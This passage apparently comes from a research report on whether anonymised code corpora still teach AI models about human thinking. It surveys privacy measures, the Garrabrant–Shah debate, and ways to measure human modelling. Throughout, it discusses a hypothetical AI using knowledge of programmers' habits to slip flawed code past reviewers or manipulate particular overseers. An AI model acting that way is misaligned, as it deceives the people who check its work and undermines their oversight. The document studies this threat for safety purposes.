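Critics regard some of these inferences as privacy violations, even if the definition of differential privacy permits them. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, has suggested in reply that people may be entitled to privacy for data they own, but not for all data about them. The two sides disagree about what counts as privacy, but both accept that the pattern remains available after a differentially private release, which is what matters to someone who wants to keep a human model out of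 an AI system.

*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) identifies gaps in l-diversity, which requires a variety of sensitive values within each set of matching records, and proposes t-closeness in response. In one example, 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus. A set of matching records in which half the results are positive is as diverse as possible, yet it raises the apparent chance that each person in the set is positive from 1% to 50%.

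Li and colleagues separate what an observer learns into two steps. The observer starts with a belief B₀ about someone's sensitive attribute and updates it to B₁ after seeing only the attribute's overall distribution Q in the table. The observer then finds the set of records that could be the person's, sees the attribute's distribution P within that set, and updates the belief to B₂. t-closeness limits the change from B₁ to B₂ by requiring the distance between P and Q to be at most t. It does not limit the change from B₀ to B₁. Li and colleagues argue that any version of the table would reveal Q, that Q is what makes the table useful, and that a large change from B₀ to B₁ is a sign of valuable data.

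For an attribute with two values, the distance is the difference between two proportions. Suppose a corpus consists of sets of authors whom an attribution method cannot tell apart, and 42% of the authors in every set made the error. P and Q are then identical, so t = 0, the best possible score. The score would also be 0 if every author had made the error, even though an observer would then know for certain that each of them had. The more uniformly people share a habit, the more easily a corpus that displays it satisfies t-closeness.

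### Inferring a property of the training data

Sometimes the owner of a dataset does want to hide an aggregate. A company may not want competitors to learn the age or income profile of its customers. Lebanon has not held a national census since 1932 because the balance between religious groups is so sensitive. Research on such cases is closer to measuring population-level leakage than research on individual privacy is.

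Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, describe the attack as a game. A trainer flips a coin to choose between two possible distributions of data, draws a dataset from the chosen one and trains a model on it. The attacker receives the model and guesses which distribution the trainer used. In the shared-error example, the attacker might try to tell whether the training programs came from a population where 42% of programmers make the error or one where 10% do. The baseline is an attacker who guesses without the model and is right half the time.

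An accuracy figure alone can mislead, because widely separated proportions are easier to tell apart than close ones. Suri and Evans therefore convert accuracy into the number of training records that an attacker would have to see directly to do as well. If the two proportions are α₀ < α₁ and the attack has accuracy ω, the number is

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(α₀/α₁, (1 − α₁)/(1 − α₀))).

An attack that distinguishes a proportion of 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy reveals as much as about 42 records would, while one that distinguishes 50% from 100% with the same accuracy reveals only as much as two or three. These figures are based on an upper limit on the accuracy any test could achieve with n records, so a real test may need more records to match the attack.

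One of the attacks needs no access to the model's parameters. The attacker runs the model on samples from both distributions and picks the distribution on which the model is more accurate. Another attack takes more computation. The attacker trains hundreds of models on data with known proportions, then trains a meta-classifier on their parameters to learn how the parameters differ with those proportions.

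When the meta-classifier estimated a proportion directly, the leakage varied widely between tasks. One set of models judged from hand X-rays whether a patient was above a certain age. Their parameters still let the attack estimate the share of female patients in the training data about as accurately as someone who had seen 269 of the records. If half the patients were female, the typical error would be about 3 percentage points. For models that predicted income from census records, the same kind of attack was only about as accurate as seeing 9 records, which by the same calculation is a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

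Suri and Evans note that differential privacy does not prevent these attacks, because it obscures the contributions of individual records, while the attacker wants to learn a property of the distribution they came from. It had already failed as a defence in earlier experiments, as one would expect from the example with a million programs. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not work well either, since other attributes correlate with it. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because nobody knows how close existing attacks are to the best possible one.

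### Hiding a property that someone has named

A framework called Pufferfish lets the owner of the data choose what to protect, including aggregates. In *Pufferfish* (2014), Kifer and Machanavajjhala ask an expert in the field the data come from to supply three things:

- **Potential secrets.** These are statements that an attacker should not be able to confirm or rule out, such as "42% of programmers make this error".
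- **Pairs of secrets.** The two statements in a pair exclude each other, and the release must not help an attacker decide between them. For example, "42% make this error" might be paired with "10% make this error".
- **Data distributions.** Each distribution θ describes one way the data could have arisen, and represents the beliefs of one possible attacker.

A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ, every distribution θ that allows both and every output ω,

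P(M(Data) = ω | sᵢ, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Data) = ω | sⱼ, θ),

and the same holds with sᵢ and sⱼ exchanged. If an attacker thought before the release that 42% was twice as likely as 10%, then with ε = 0.1 the attacker must afterwards think it between 1.81 and 2.21 times as likely. This restores Dalenius's baseline, but only for the secrets and attackers on the expert's list.

*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2021) applied Pufferfish to aggregates and distinguished two kinds of secret. Dataset attribute privacy protects a property of the dataset itself, such as the share of one hospital's patients who have a disease. Distributional attribute privacy protects the distribution the data came from. For a code corpus, the two secrets would be the error rate in the corpus and the error rate among programmers in general. These rates would be nearly equal in a random sample of a million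 programs but could differ widely in a small or highly selected corpus. For a no-human-model design, the general rate is the relevant one.

Distribution privacy, which Kawamoto and Murakami introduced in 2019, states the requirement more directly. The owner lists pairs of distributions, and the output must be almost equally likely under both members of each pair. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2023) presents a practical way to do this, the Expected Value Mechanism. For example, a publisher might want to release the average length of a million programs without revealing whether 42% or 10% of programmers make the error.

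1. Work out the expected value of the statistic under each distribution. Programs with the error might be slightly shorter, so that the average is 60.0 lines if 42% of programmers make it and 60.5 lines if 10% do.
2. Take the largest difference over all the listed pairs, here 0.5 lines.
3. Add Laplace noise with a scale equal to this difference divided by ε. For ε = 0.1, the scale is 5 lines.

The method works if the statistic varies in the same way under both distributions and only its average shifts. The more strongly the statistic is related to the secret, the more noise it needs, and a statistic unrelated to the error would need none. But if the publisher wanted to release the error rate itself, the statistic would be the secret, and the difference of 0.32 would require a noise scale of 3.2, making the figure useless.

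Chen and Ohrimenko tested several versions on records from the 1994 US census. They released five statistics about each group of 100 people: average age, average years of education, average weekly working hours, the number of women and the number who had never married. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of the group earned more than $50,000. Without protection, an attacker guessed correctly 75% of the time. With ε = 0.1, accuracy fell nearly to the 50% expected from random guessing.

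The protection made the statistics much less accurate. At the slightly weaker setting of ε = 0.2, the basic version with Gaussian noise had a combined error of 177 across the five statistics, or noise of around 80 on each one, although the two counts can only lie between 0 and 100. The best version concentrates the noise in the direction in which the statistics change with the secret and adds less where natural variation already hides it. This reduced the error to 70. Group differential privacy, applied to all 100 people at once, had an error of 7,395. Designing the noise around a particular secret therefore greatly reduces the error, but at this level of protection even the best version preserves little of the original statistics. With ε = 5 its error dropped to 1.2, but larger values of ε also gave weaker protection against the attack.

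The experiments were also much simpler than training on code. Chen and Ohrimenko protected five numbers, which they assumed followed a bell-shaped distribution. They estimated the distribution's parameters by repeatedly sampling groups with the right income mix. Protecting a trained model in the same way would require knowing how the model's parameters or outputs shift when the secret changes.

Repeated releases can also defeat a privacy measure. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs a procedure that leaks nothing about the secret when it runs once but can reveal the entire dataset when it runs twice. Suppose the secret is whether most programs in a corpus contain the error. The procedure generates a fake corpus for which the opposite is true, drawn from the distribution the attacker already believes in. It then publishes both, always with the high-error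 corpus first. An attacker who sees one pair cannot tell which corpus is real, so the odds on the secret do not change. The second run pairs the same real corpus with a new fake one. The real corpus is then probably the only one that appears in both pairs, so the attacker can identify it and learn the secret.

The example is artificial, but a developer who trains several models on the same corpus also makes several releases. With differential privacy, the values of ε add up across releases, so the total is easy to track. Bai and colleagues proved that a Pufferfish procedure can have this property only if it also meets conditions like those of differential privacy. They also showed how to build such a procedure for tabular data by starting with one that is differentially private for each entry, calculating how strongly the entries influence one another, and adjusting ε to match. The guarantee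 still covers only the secrets and distributions that the designer specified.

A developer could list only known habits as secrets to protect, such as the forgotten blank line and the faulty midpoint, and noise that hides one property may not hide another. To protect every conceivable secret, the procedure would have to make almost all possible datasets look alike. Kifer and Machanavajjhala note that nobody could then estimate even the number of cancer patients in a medical table. They add that a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the data is little more useful than releasing nothing.

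## Why an anonymous corpus can still teach a model about humans

A developer who can't hide every fact about people might still treat a good privacy score as a sign that a model trained on the corpus will know little about them. The following argument explains why that would be a mistake:

1. The abilities that worry Kumar and Garrabrant, such as predicting which flaws reviewers will miss and manipulating people, depend mostly on general knowledge of how people think.
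2. A model can learn how people think in general from data whose authors nobody can identify.
3. Anonymity measures such as attribution accuracy, k-anonymity and differential privacy do not measure how much a corpus reveals about people in general.
4. A corpus can therefore pass all these tests and still give a model the knowledge behind those abilities, so passing them is not evidence that the model lacks a human model.

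The claim about anonymity measures follows from their definitions, but the claims about what manipulation requires and what models can learn from anonymous data need evidence.

### General knowledge and knowledge of individuals

A system that has learned that reviewers tend to read past `(low + high) / 2` can use this against a reviewer it has never encountered. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much more persuasive a model becomes when it also has information about the particular person. In the study, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after discussing a political issue with one of 19 language models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Others also used nine facts about the person, such as age and party.

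Personal information increased the models' effect on opinions by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and by no more than 1 point with any method. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, so almost all of the effect came from arguments that would work on many people. But the participants were ordinary adults discussing politics, not experts checking a design for flaws.

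Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, provide evidence that models can learn about people from anonymous data. They trained 14 language models on 10.7 million choices made by over 60,000 anonymous participants in 160 psychology experiments. In one experiment, people saw shapes such as a small white triangle and had to work out a rule for sorting them. Oh and Gobet then tested the models on participants who were not in the training data. The typical probability that one small model gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 48% before this training to 59% afterwards, a gain of 0.29 bits per choice.

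The models' input also included each new participant's earlier choices, so they might have just been continuing that person's habits. To check, Oh and Gobet kept the earlier choices but masked what the participants had seen and what feedback they had received. Predictions fell below chance, so the models must have learned how people respond to particular situations. The models had already been trained on a great deal of human text, so this further training added to an existing model of humans.

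### A language model with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, on web pages, code and scientific articles. The training procedure adds noise and limits how much each passage of 1,024 tokens can influence the model. With ε at most 2, one passage can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. The guarantee covers passages rather than people, so it is weaker for someone who wrote many of them.

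To test for memorization, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas earlier Gemma models without this protection had all memorized some text.

The model nevertheless learned about people. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains questions about everyday social situations, such as why Jordan leaned towards Tracy to tell her a secret (so that no one else would hear). Each question has three possible answers (*Neural Theory-of-Mind*, 2022), so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table compares the private model with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy.

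| Test | Guessing | Private model | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33.3% | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations of everyday events) | 25% | 39.1% | 61.0% |
| TriviaQA (specific facts) | about 0% | 11.2% | 39.8% |

The private model kept about 80% of the other model's advantage over guessing on SocialIQA, compared with 28% on TriviaQA. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found that the private model was less accurate when writing about specific topics, such as science, where its average accuracy score was 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

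The large drop on HellaSwag shows that private training can also reduce general knowledge. The comparison is confounded, since Gemma 3 1B also had a newer design and training method. Neither model did very well on SocialIQA, but a model trained under a strict privacy guarantee can still learn something about why people act as they do.

### Two invented corpora

Suppose a random generator produces 10,000 programs without using any human code, and a script assigns ten of them to each of 1,000 invented authors. The script gives each author a unique random number and puts it in a comment at the top of that author's programs. An attribution method that has seen one program by each author can attribute all the others correctly. Each program reveals log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits about its nominal author, but nothing about how people think. A real generator would reflect some of its builder's choices, but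 the random numbers would add no further information about people.

Deleting the comments would reduce attribution accuracy from 100% to 0.1%, but a model trained on the corpus would still learn exactly as much about people as before.

Suppose that 1,000 real people write ten programs each and someone shuffles the author labels at random. The labels are then unrelated to the programs, so no attribution method can exceed 0.1% accuracy except by luck. The programs have not changed, so if 42% of them omitted a final blank line before the shuffle, 42% still do.

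Shuffling alone would not protect the authors from an attacker who had samples of their code from elsewhere, unless all 1,000 people had exactly the same habits.

Let I(X;A) be the mutual information between a program X and its author label A, and I(X;U) the mutual information between X and a fact U about people in general. The generated corpus has I(X;A) ≈ 10 bits and I(X;U) = 0, while the shuffled corpus has I(X;A) = 0 and I(X;U) > 0, so neither quantity limits the other.

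The inequality for group attributes, I(X;G) ≤ I(X;A), has no equivalent for U, because knowing which of 1,000 people wrote a program does not reveal how often people in general forget a final step.

### The constant-label problem

One might instead train a classifier to detect what is human about a program. Let L be a label that says whether a person wrote it. In a human corpus, L is always "human", so its entropy is zero and

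I(X;L) ≤ H(L) = 0.

When humans wrote every sample in a corpus, a classifier can always be right by answering "human", without learning anything. Dividing the corpus by region or experience does not help, because every group consists of people, and comparing the groups can't reveal what they have in common.

Epidemiologists have the same problem. Rose (1985) pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a cause of disease, comparing people within that population will not reveal the cause. It will only show what makes some people more susceptible than others. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Smoking would not explain why only some of them got lung cancer, and researchers might have to compare this population with one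 that smokes less to find the link.

Even where exposure varies, differences between individuals can give a misleading impression of how much a cause matters. In a study of British civil servants that Marmot describes, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of it. Yet 95% of those who did die of it were smokers. Similarly, a mental habit that is almost no help in identifying who wrote a program might cause the same bug in thousands of programs.

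Adding a contrast corpus gives L a second value, but a classifier can then separate the two corpora without detecting anything about human thinking. For example, if the contrast corpus were the generated one with its random numbers, a classifier could tell the two apart perfectly by looking for a number in the first comment.

### What removing style achieves

Tools that hide authorship can also remove some general knowledge about people. Comments show how programmers explain things to one another, and names show which distinctions they consider important. For any feature of style, one can write author A's rate as

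r_A = r + d_A,

where r is the average among all authors and d_A is the author's departure from it. Attribution depends only on the departures, but a human model can also use the average.

Suppose Ana puts a comment at the start of 90% of her functions and Ben does so for 30% of his, so the average is 60%. One tool moves comments at random between their programs until both have a rate of 60%. An attacker can no longer use the rate to tell Ana from Ben, but the average and the wording of the comments remain. A second tool deletes every comment, which removes both. If the rate was the only clue to authorship, both tools reduce attribution to chance, but only the second removes what comments reveal about people in general.

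A developer can learn something about the remaining human information from a list of what a tool deletes, but not from the attribution score.

### Knowledge of particular overseers

An AI system might still benefit from knowing the people who check its work. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small average benefit, and results from other studies vary. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, and large studies in which personalization added little to a strong general message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals by language models raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

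Demographic facts may also be a poor guide to what an AI system could do with a record of someone's mistakes. The people who oversee an AI system are often programmers, and their public code may be in its training corpus. If one of them, Ana, has repeatedly written code that overflows, that history is probably a better predictor of what she will miss in a review than her age is. It therefore makes sense to hide the authorship of code by likely overseers, or to leave that code out of the corpus.

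This protects them only until the system starts working with them. It can then see which of its changes Ana approves, and general knowledge of people will help it interpret what it sees.

### Whether code reveals enough to matter

A model can learn that programmers forget a final blank line without learning how to win someone's trust. Oh and Gobet found that even models trained directly on human choices had trouble with unfamiliar situations. All 14 of their models beat the best model not trained on human choices when tested on the experiments in their training data, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Code differs more from conversation than one psychology experiment does from another, so a model trained only on code might be bad at manipulating people.

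But getting a flawed program past a reviewer mainly requires knowing which mistakes programmers make and overlook. Code provides direct evidence of these mistakes, so the model would not have to generalize far from what it had learned.

Persuasion may also require less psychology than the argument assumes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most effective instruction they tested was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A system that knew little about people might therefore still mislead them with many plausible technical claims.

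This weakens the claim that manipulation depends mainly on knowledge of people, and so weakens some of the case for avoiding human models. However, all these language models had learned from human text, so the experiments can't show how persuasive a system would be without it.

A more capable system could also infer more from the same code. It could infer roughly how long people live from a form that rejects ages above 120, and when they sleep from the timing of reminders. The data-processing inequality limits what it can learn from the code, but better systems can get closer to that limit. Developers would therefore have to repeat their measurements as models improve.

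Counting any trace of human influence as a human model is too strict for this purpose, because perhaps only the equations of fundamental physics would then be acceptable training material. A system can contain information about how long people live without being able to predict which bugs a reviewer will miss.

### The cost of removing human information

Removing every trace of people would leave little of the corpus, because people chose the problems and wrote the solutions. A model trained without programs for sending messages, buying things or compressing images would learn less about people, but also less about programming.

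Developers face a similar trade-off when they remove dangerous knowledge from training data. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this approach as promising and suggests it may prevent complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop weapons, better than simple harmful behaviour, such as producing offensive text. But developers can't easily confirm they have found all the harmful material in a very large dataset, and removing abilities can make a model less useful. Information about people is probably harder to isolate than instructions for a weapon, because almost every program written by a human contains some.

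Some evidence about people is easy to remove from a corpus. Correcting the midpoint calculation in every binary search would remove evidence of a common mistake and also make the corpus better training material. The choice of problems is harder to hide, because a developer would have to discard useful programs or add others to change the mix. To decide which losses are worthwhile, the developer needs to know how much each change reduces what the model learns about people, which attribution accuracy can't measure.

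### The exchange between Garrabrant and Shah

Even if a developer could remove human information cheaply, doing without a human model might make the system less safe. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote "Thoughts on Human Models" with Kumar, discussed this in February 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021), in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, published an edited transcript. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

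Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on who trains it. A physics system needs to know little about people, even if people provide the feedback. Garrabrant replied that the feedback itself can teach the system about people when they supervise how it reasons. Shah accepted this and distinguished feedback on results from feedback on process. Whether a physics answer is correct has little to do with people, but whether the reasoning behind it was good is a human judgement, unless there is a standard of good reasoning that doesn't depend on people.

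Shah guessed, using figures he said he had made up, that feedback on process might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold. It might add only 1% in a sales or marketing system, because the task already requires so much knowledge of people.

However, feedback on process is also a safety measure, because it lets people correct a system that reaches good results through dangerous reasoning. Without it, developers might have to let the system's reasoning develop through something like evolution, and they might not understand the result. Other safety measures also need a model of humans. For example, LawZero wants its Scientist AI to check another system's proposed actions by predicting whether they would harm people.

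Garrabrant agreed that reasoning without human supervision is risky, but he considered it a different kind of risk from manipulation. His main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019 and now concerned what people can detect inside a system. He thought researchers might learn, with perhaps 20 years of work, to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that models people is using the model honestly or to manipulate them. Shah agreed that this would be harder, but was much more optimistic about oversight in general.

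Shah thought that a system trained only on science might be the safer option if it was somewhat more capable than people. He worried more about a much more capable system, because a system with goals might seek more resources and learn about people to get them. Garrabrant also saw the approach as temporary, and hoped that such a system could help people reach a point where they could build something safer.

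By the end, Garrabrant was unsure which approach was riskier and wanted researchers to work on both, partly because so few were trying to avoid human models. Shah still thought that a plan with very little human modelling was unlikely to succeed and would not put resources into it, though he favoured steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Neither offered experimental evidence, and much of their disagreement is about how well people will be able to oversee advanced systems.

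Garrabrant also warned against using mutual information by itself to decide whether a system models people, because it is too hard to calculate and depends on what one assumes about the possible systems and people. To avoid counting all the information a system and a person share about the world as evidence of a human model, another participant, Donald Hobson, suggested measuring what remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant thought the right concept might resemble mutual information but that nobody had invented it yet.

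Feedback also limits what a clean corpus can achieve. A coding system rewarded for reviewers' approval can learn what they overlook, whereas a reward for passing automated tests gives it little information about them. A developer who removed every shared error from the corpus and then trained the system on approval would put some of that knowledge back.

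## Measuring what a code corpus teaches about people

A researcher can measure what a code corpus teaches about people by training a model on it and testing how well the model predicts human behaviour. Most existing studies instead test models that companies already trained on a mixture of code and ordinary text. These studies can show whether a model resembles programmers in some respect, but not how much of the resemblance comes from code.

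### Models that repeat old bugs

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models repeat mistakes that programmers made years earlier. They used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their corrections from open-source Java projects. For each of 546 bugs, they gave seven models the code before the faulty line and asked them to continue it. A fragment like this can't run, so they compared the text of the first line each model wrote with the faulty line and the corrected one.

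On average, a model produced 151 lines that matched or resembled the correction and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. The rest resembled neither. Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, although their published counts give 415 out of 1,043, or about 40%. The share was 82.61% for GPT-4o and 15% for Gemma-7B.

A model can reproduce a known bug without having learned how people make mistakes. The Defects4J projects are public, so a model may have memorized the files. GPT-4o reproduced the faulty line 152 times and the corrected line 151 times, as it might if it had memorized both versions. In one case, a programmer had to fetch data from `p1` and then `p2`, but wrote `p1` both times. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have memorized the file or continued the pattern of the line above, and neither requires any knowledge of how people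 make copying mistakes. Guo and colleagues found similar results with newer bugs that the models were less likely to have seen, which weakens memorization as a full explanation.

A model can also predict a human mistake without making it. Suppose a model always prints the final blank line that 42% of Huang's contest programmers forgot, but correctly predicts that about 42% of people will forget it. Its code would not reveal that it has the kind of knowledge a no-human-model design is supposed to exclude. A good test therefore has the model predict what people will do as well as write code.

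### Confusing code and brain responses

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's reactions to code with those of programmers. The study used 72 pairs of short Java programs. One program in each pair contained a construct known to confuse people, such as `int R = 3 + V1++;`, which uses a variable and changes it in the same line. The other program did the same thing more clearly.

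They measured the model's reaction by its perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. For the programmers, they used Bergum and colleagues' recordings of brain activity and eye movements from 24 people, and examined a signal that appears about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after someone looks at something plausible but unexpected.

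The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had higher perplexity on the confusing constructs than on the clear ones. Among the confusing constructs, higher perplexity was associated with a stronger brain signal (a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 means identical order). Among the clear versions, the correlation was only 0.05, which is compatible with no relationship. The experiment had at most 12 usable recordings for any construct, and the participants were programmers of intermediate skill.

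The model's response may reflect the rarity of the code rather than anything about people. Programmers seldom write `3 + V1++`, so people don't expect it and a model assigns it a low probability. But it may be rare partly because programmers avoid code they find confusing, in which case its frequency in a corpus carries information about human comprehension. Researchers could check this by training the same model on a corpus in which the confusing and clear versions are equally common. If the correlation disappeared, the model must have learned it from the frequencies.

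Perplexity is not a general measure of how hard code is for people. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) compared it with CodeHealth, a score designed to reflect how hard a file is for a person to understand. The two measures were essentially unrelated across 5,000 Python solutions to contest problems. CodeHealth was better than perplexity at predicting whether an AI model would break a program while refactoring it. Some of the researchers work for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth. The result doesn't contradict the brain study, which looked at a few tokens at a time, because one confusing expression has little effect on a whole file's average perplexity.

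### Bugs that agents find and maintainers fix

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference between the bugs that AI coding agents report and those that people fix. The researchers took the 1 January 2025 versions of 20 open-source projects and identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked agents based on ten models to find bugs in those versions. The best agent found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and at most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched one of the 2,457.

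Most of the other reports were also correct. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the reports that matched no maintainer's fix, and its verdicts largely agreed with those of a human grader. The agents were finding real bugs, but of different kinds:

| Type of bug | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Boundary value not handled, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
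| No code for one supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

The agents resembled one another much more than they resembled the maintainers. Even within a single type of bug, repeated runs of one agent typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes.

This is evidence against the idea that models trained on human code automatically look at code as people do. But *PROBE* measures which bugs agents find, not which bugs they make. Maintainers also often learn of a bug because a user runs into it, whereas the agents mainly read the code. Maintainers' fixes were more than twice as likely to involve bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one operating system.

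The agents also weren't asked to predict the maintainers' behaviour. An agent told to report every bug would include ones it expected the maintainers to ignore, however well it could predict them. The same data could support a more relevant test, in which researchers show a model two real bugs, one that maintainers fixed within 18 months and one that they left alone, and ask it which was fixed. A model that did well would have learned something about what maintainers notice or care about.

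### Predicting what people do

The most direct measure of a human model is how much a corpus helps a model predict people it has never encountered. A researcher trains two models of the same design, one on the corpus and one on a control corpus, and compares their predictions of what people did in an experiment. If yᵢ is what person i did, the average gain is

gain = (1/n) Σ log₂ [p_corpus(yᵢ) / p_control(yᵢ)],

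where the two probabilities are the ones the models gave to yᵢ, and n is the number of people. For example, suppose 42% of people forget a blank line. The first model predicts a rate of 42% and the control model predicts 10%. On average, the first model's predictions cost 0.98 bits per person and the control's cost 1.48 bits, so the gain is 0.50 bits.

A model trained only on code can't answer English questions about what people will do, so a researcher can instead give it the start of a program and compare the probabilities it assigns to the faulty and correct continuations. A simple formula, fitted on some tasks, can convert these probabilities into a predicted human error rate for other tasks. The test should use new people and new tasks, since the model may have memorized published ones.

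The same approach works for comprehension times. Abdelsalam and colleagues describe an experiment by Casalnuovo and colleagues in which programmers read different versions of the same code. The programmers were slower and less accurate on the versions with higher perplexity. To measure what a corpus contributes, a researcher could test whether perplexity from a model trained on it predicts reading times better than the control model's perplexity does.

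This measure fails when the control model is worse at programming. A model that is good at programming can identify difficult tasks, and people make more mistakes on those, so it would predict human errors fairly well without having learned anything specific about people.

### Agreement on errors

Another approach is to give people and a model the same tasks and see whether they fail on the same ones. Some agreement is inevitable. If a person and a model each get 80 out of 100 tasks right, they will agree on many of them even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

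κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. With 80% accuracy each, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose they both fail on the same 12 tasks, and each fails on another 8 alone. They are then both right on 72 tasks, so the observed agreement is 0.84 and

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

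A κ of 0 means that the model and the person agree no more often than chance, and a κ of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same tasks. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two have the same accuracy, a κ of 0.5, for example, is what one would get if the model copied the person's result on half the tasks and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

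Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be. If the model gets 95 of 100 tasks right and the person gets 80, they can agree on at most 85, even if the person also fails all five tasks the model fails. The agreement expected by chance is 0.77, so κ can't exceed 0.35. A model that is much better than people at programming will have a low κ even if every mistake it makes is a typical human one.

The estimates are also imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 tasks. For comparison, human–machine values in the image-recognition experiments of *LAION-C* (2025) ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. A study of code would probably need thousands of tasks to detect a modest difference between two versions of a corpus.

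Kappa only takes into account whether each answer is right or wrong. Brilliant and colleagues found that two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons, so researchers should also compare the wrong answers. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, argues that human and AI coding errors have different causes even when they look alike. People's errors come from the limits of memory, attention and reasoning, while models' errors come from statistical prediction. This difference is a good reason not to conclude that a model thinks like a person, but it matters less for a no-human-model design, because a model that can predict a reviewer's mistakes from statistics alone still has information it could use against the reviewer.

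### Separating human error from task difficulty

People and models can fail on the same tasks just because those tasks are hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. A person and a model each fail on 10% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, and within each half their failures are unrelated.

1. Each fails on 30% of the tasks overall, so the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.
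2. On easy tasks, they agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. On hard tasks, they agree 50% of the time. The average is 66%.
3. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.19.

Difficulty accounts for the whole score, so the score isn't evidence that the model has picked up human errors. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the same effect makes independently written programs fail together.

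Non-human solvers can help remove the effect of task difficulty on κ. One might try short programs in order until one meets the specification, and another might repeatedly change a program at random and keep the improvements. Neither learns from human code. The researcher runs several of these solvers on every task, groups the tasks by how often the solvers fail, and calculates κ within each group. In the example, if the same tasks were hard for the solvers, this grouping would separate the two halves, and κ would drop to 0 in each.

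The most informative tasks are easy for the solvers, but people often get them wrong. In one such task, 26% of van der Meulen's programs left out a swap of two numbers. If a model trained on human code also omits the swap, or predicts that people will, the difficulty of the task is unlikely to be the reason.

However, difficulty depends on the solver. A search program that receives test cases with the larger number first will never miss the swap, because programs without it fail the tests. A person who reads only a written description has no such help. The solvers should therefore receive the same information as the people as far as possible, and it helps to use several kinds of solver. A task that is hard for all of them is probably hard for reasons unrelated to people.

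### Finding a contrast corpus

The control model's training data should resemble human code in everything except its human origin. One option is to generate random programs that follow the rules of Java. Most would do nothing useful, so a model trained on them would learn the language's grammar but little about solving problems. The model trained on human code would then have an advantage on every test that requires understanding programs.

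Programs found by search are a better contrast. A computer generates specifications, such as lists of inputs and required outputs, and searches for programs that meet them. The researcher can select programs that match the human corpus in length and in the frequency of loops and conditions, then check that the models trained on the two corpora solve new problems about equally well. But search can't yet produce anything like an accounting system without human guidance, so this works best for short programs.

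The control model also learns a little about people, because people designed the programming language and wrote the generator. The comparison therefore measures only what the human corpus adds.

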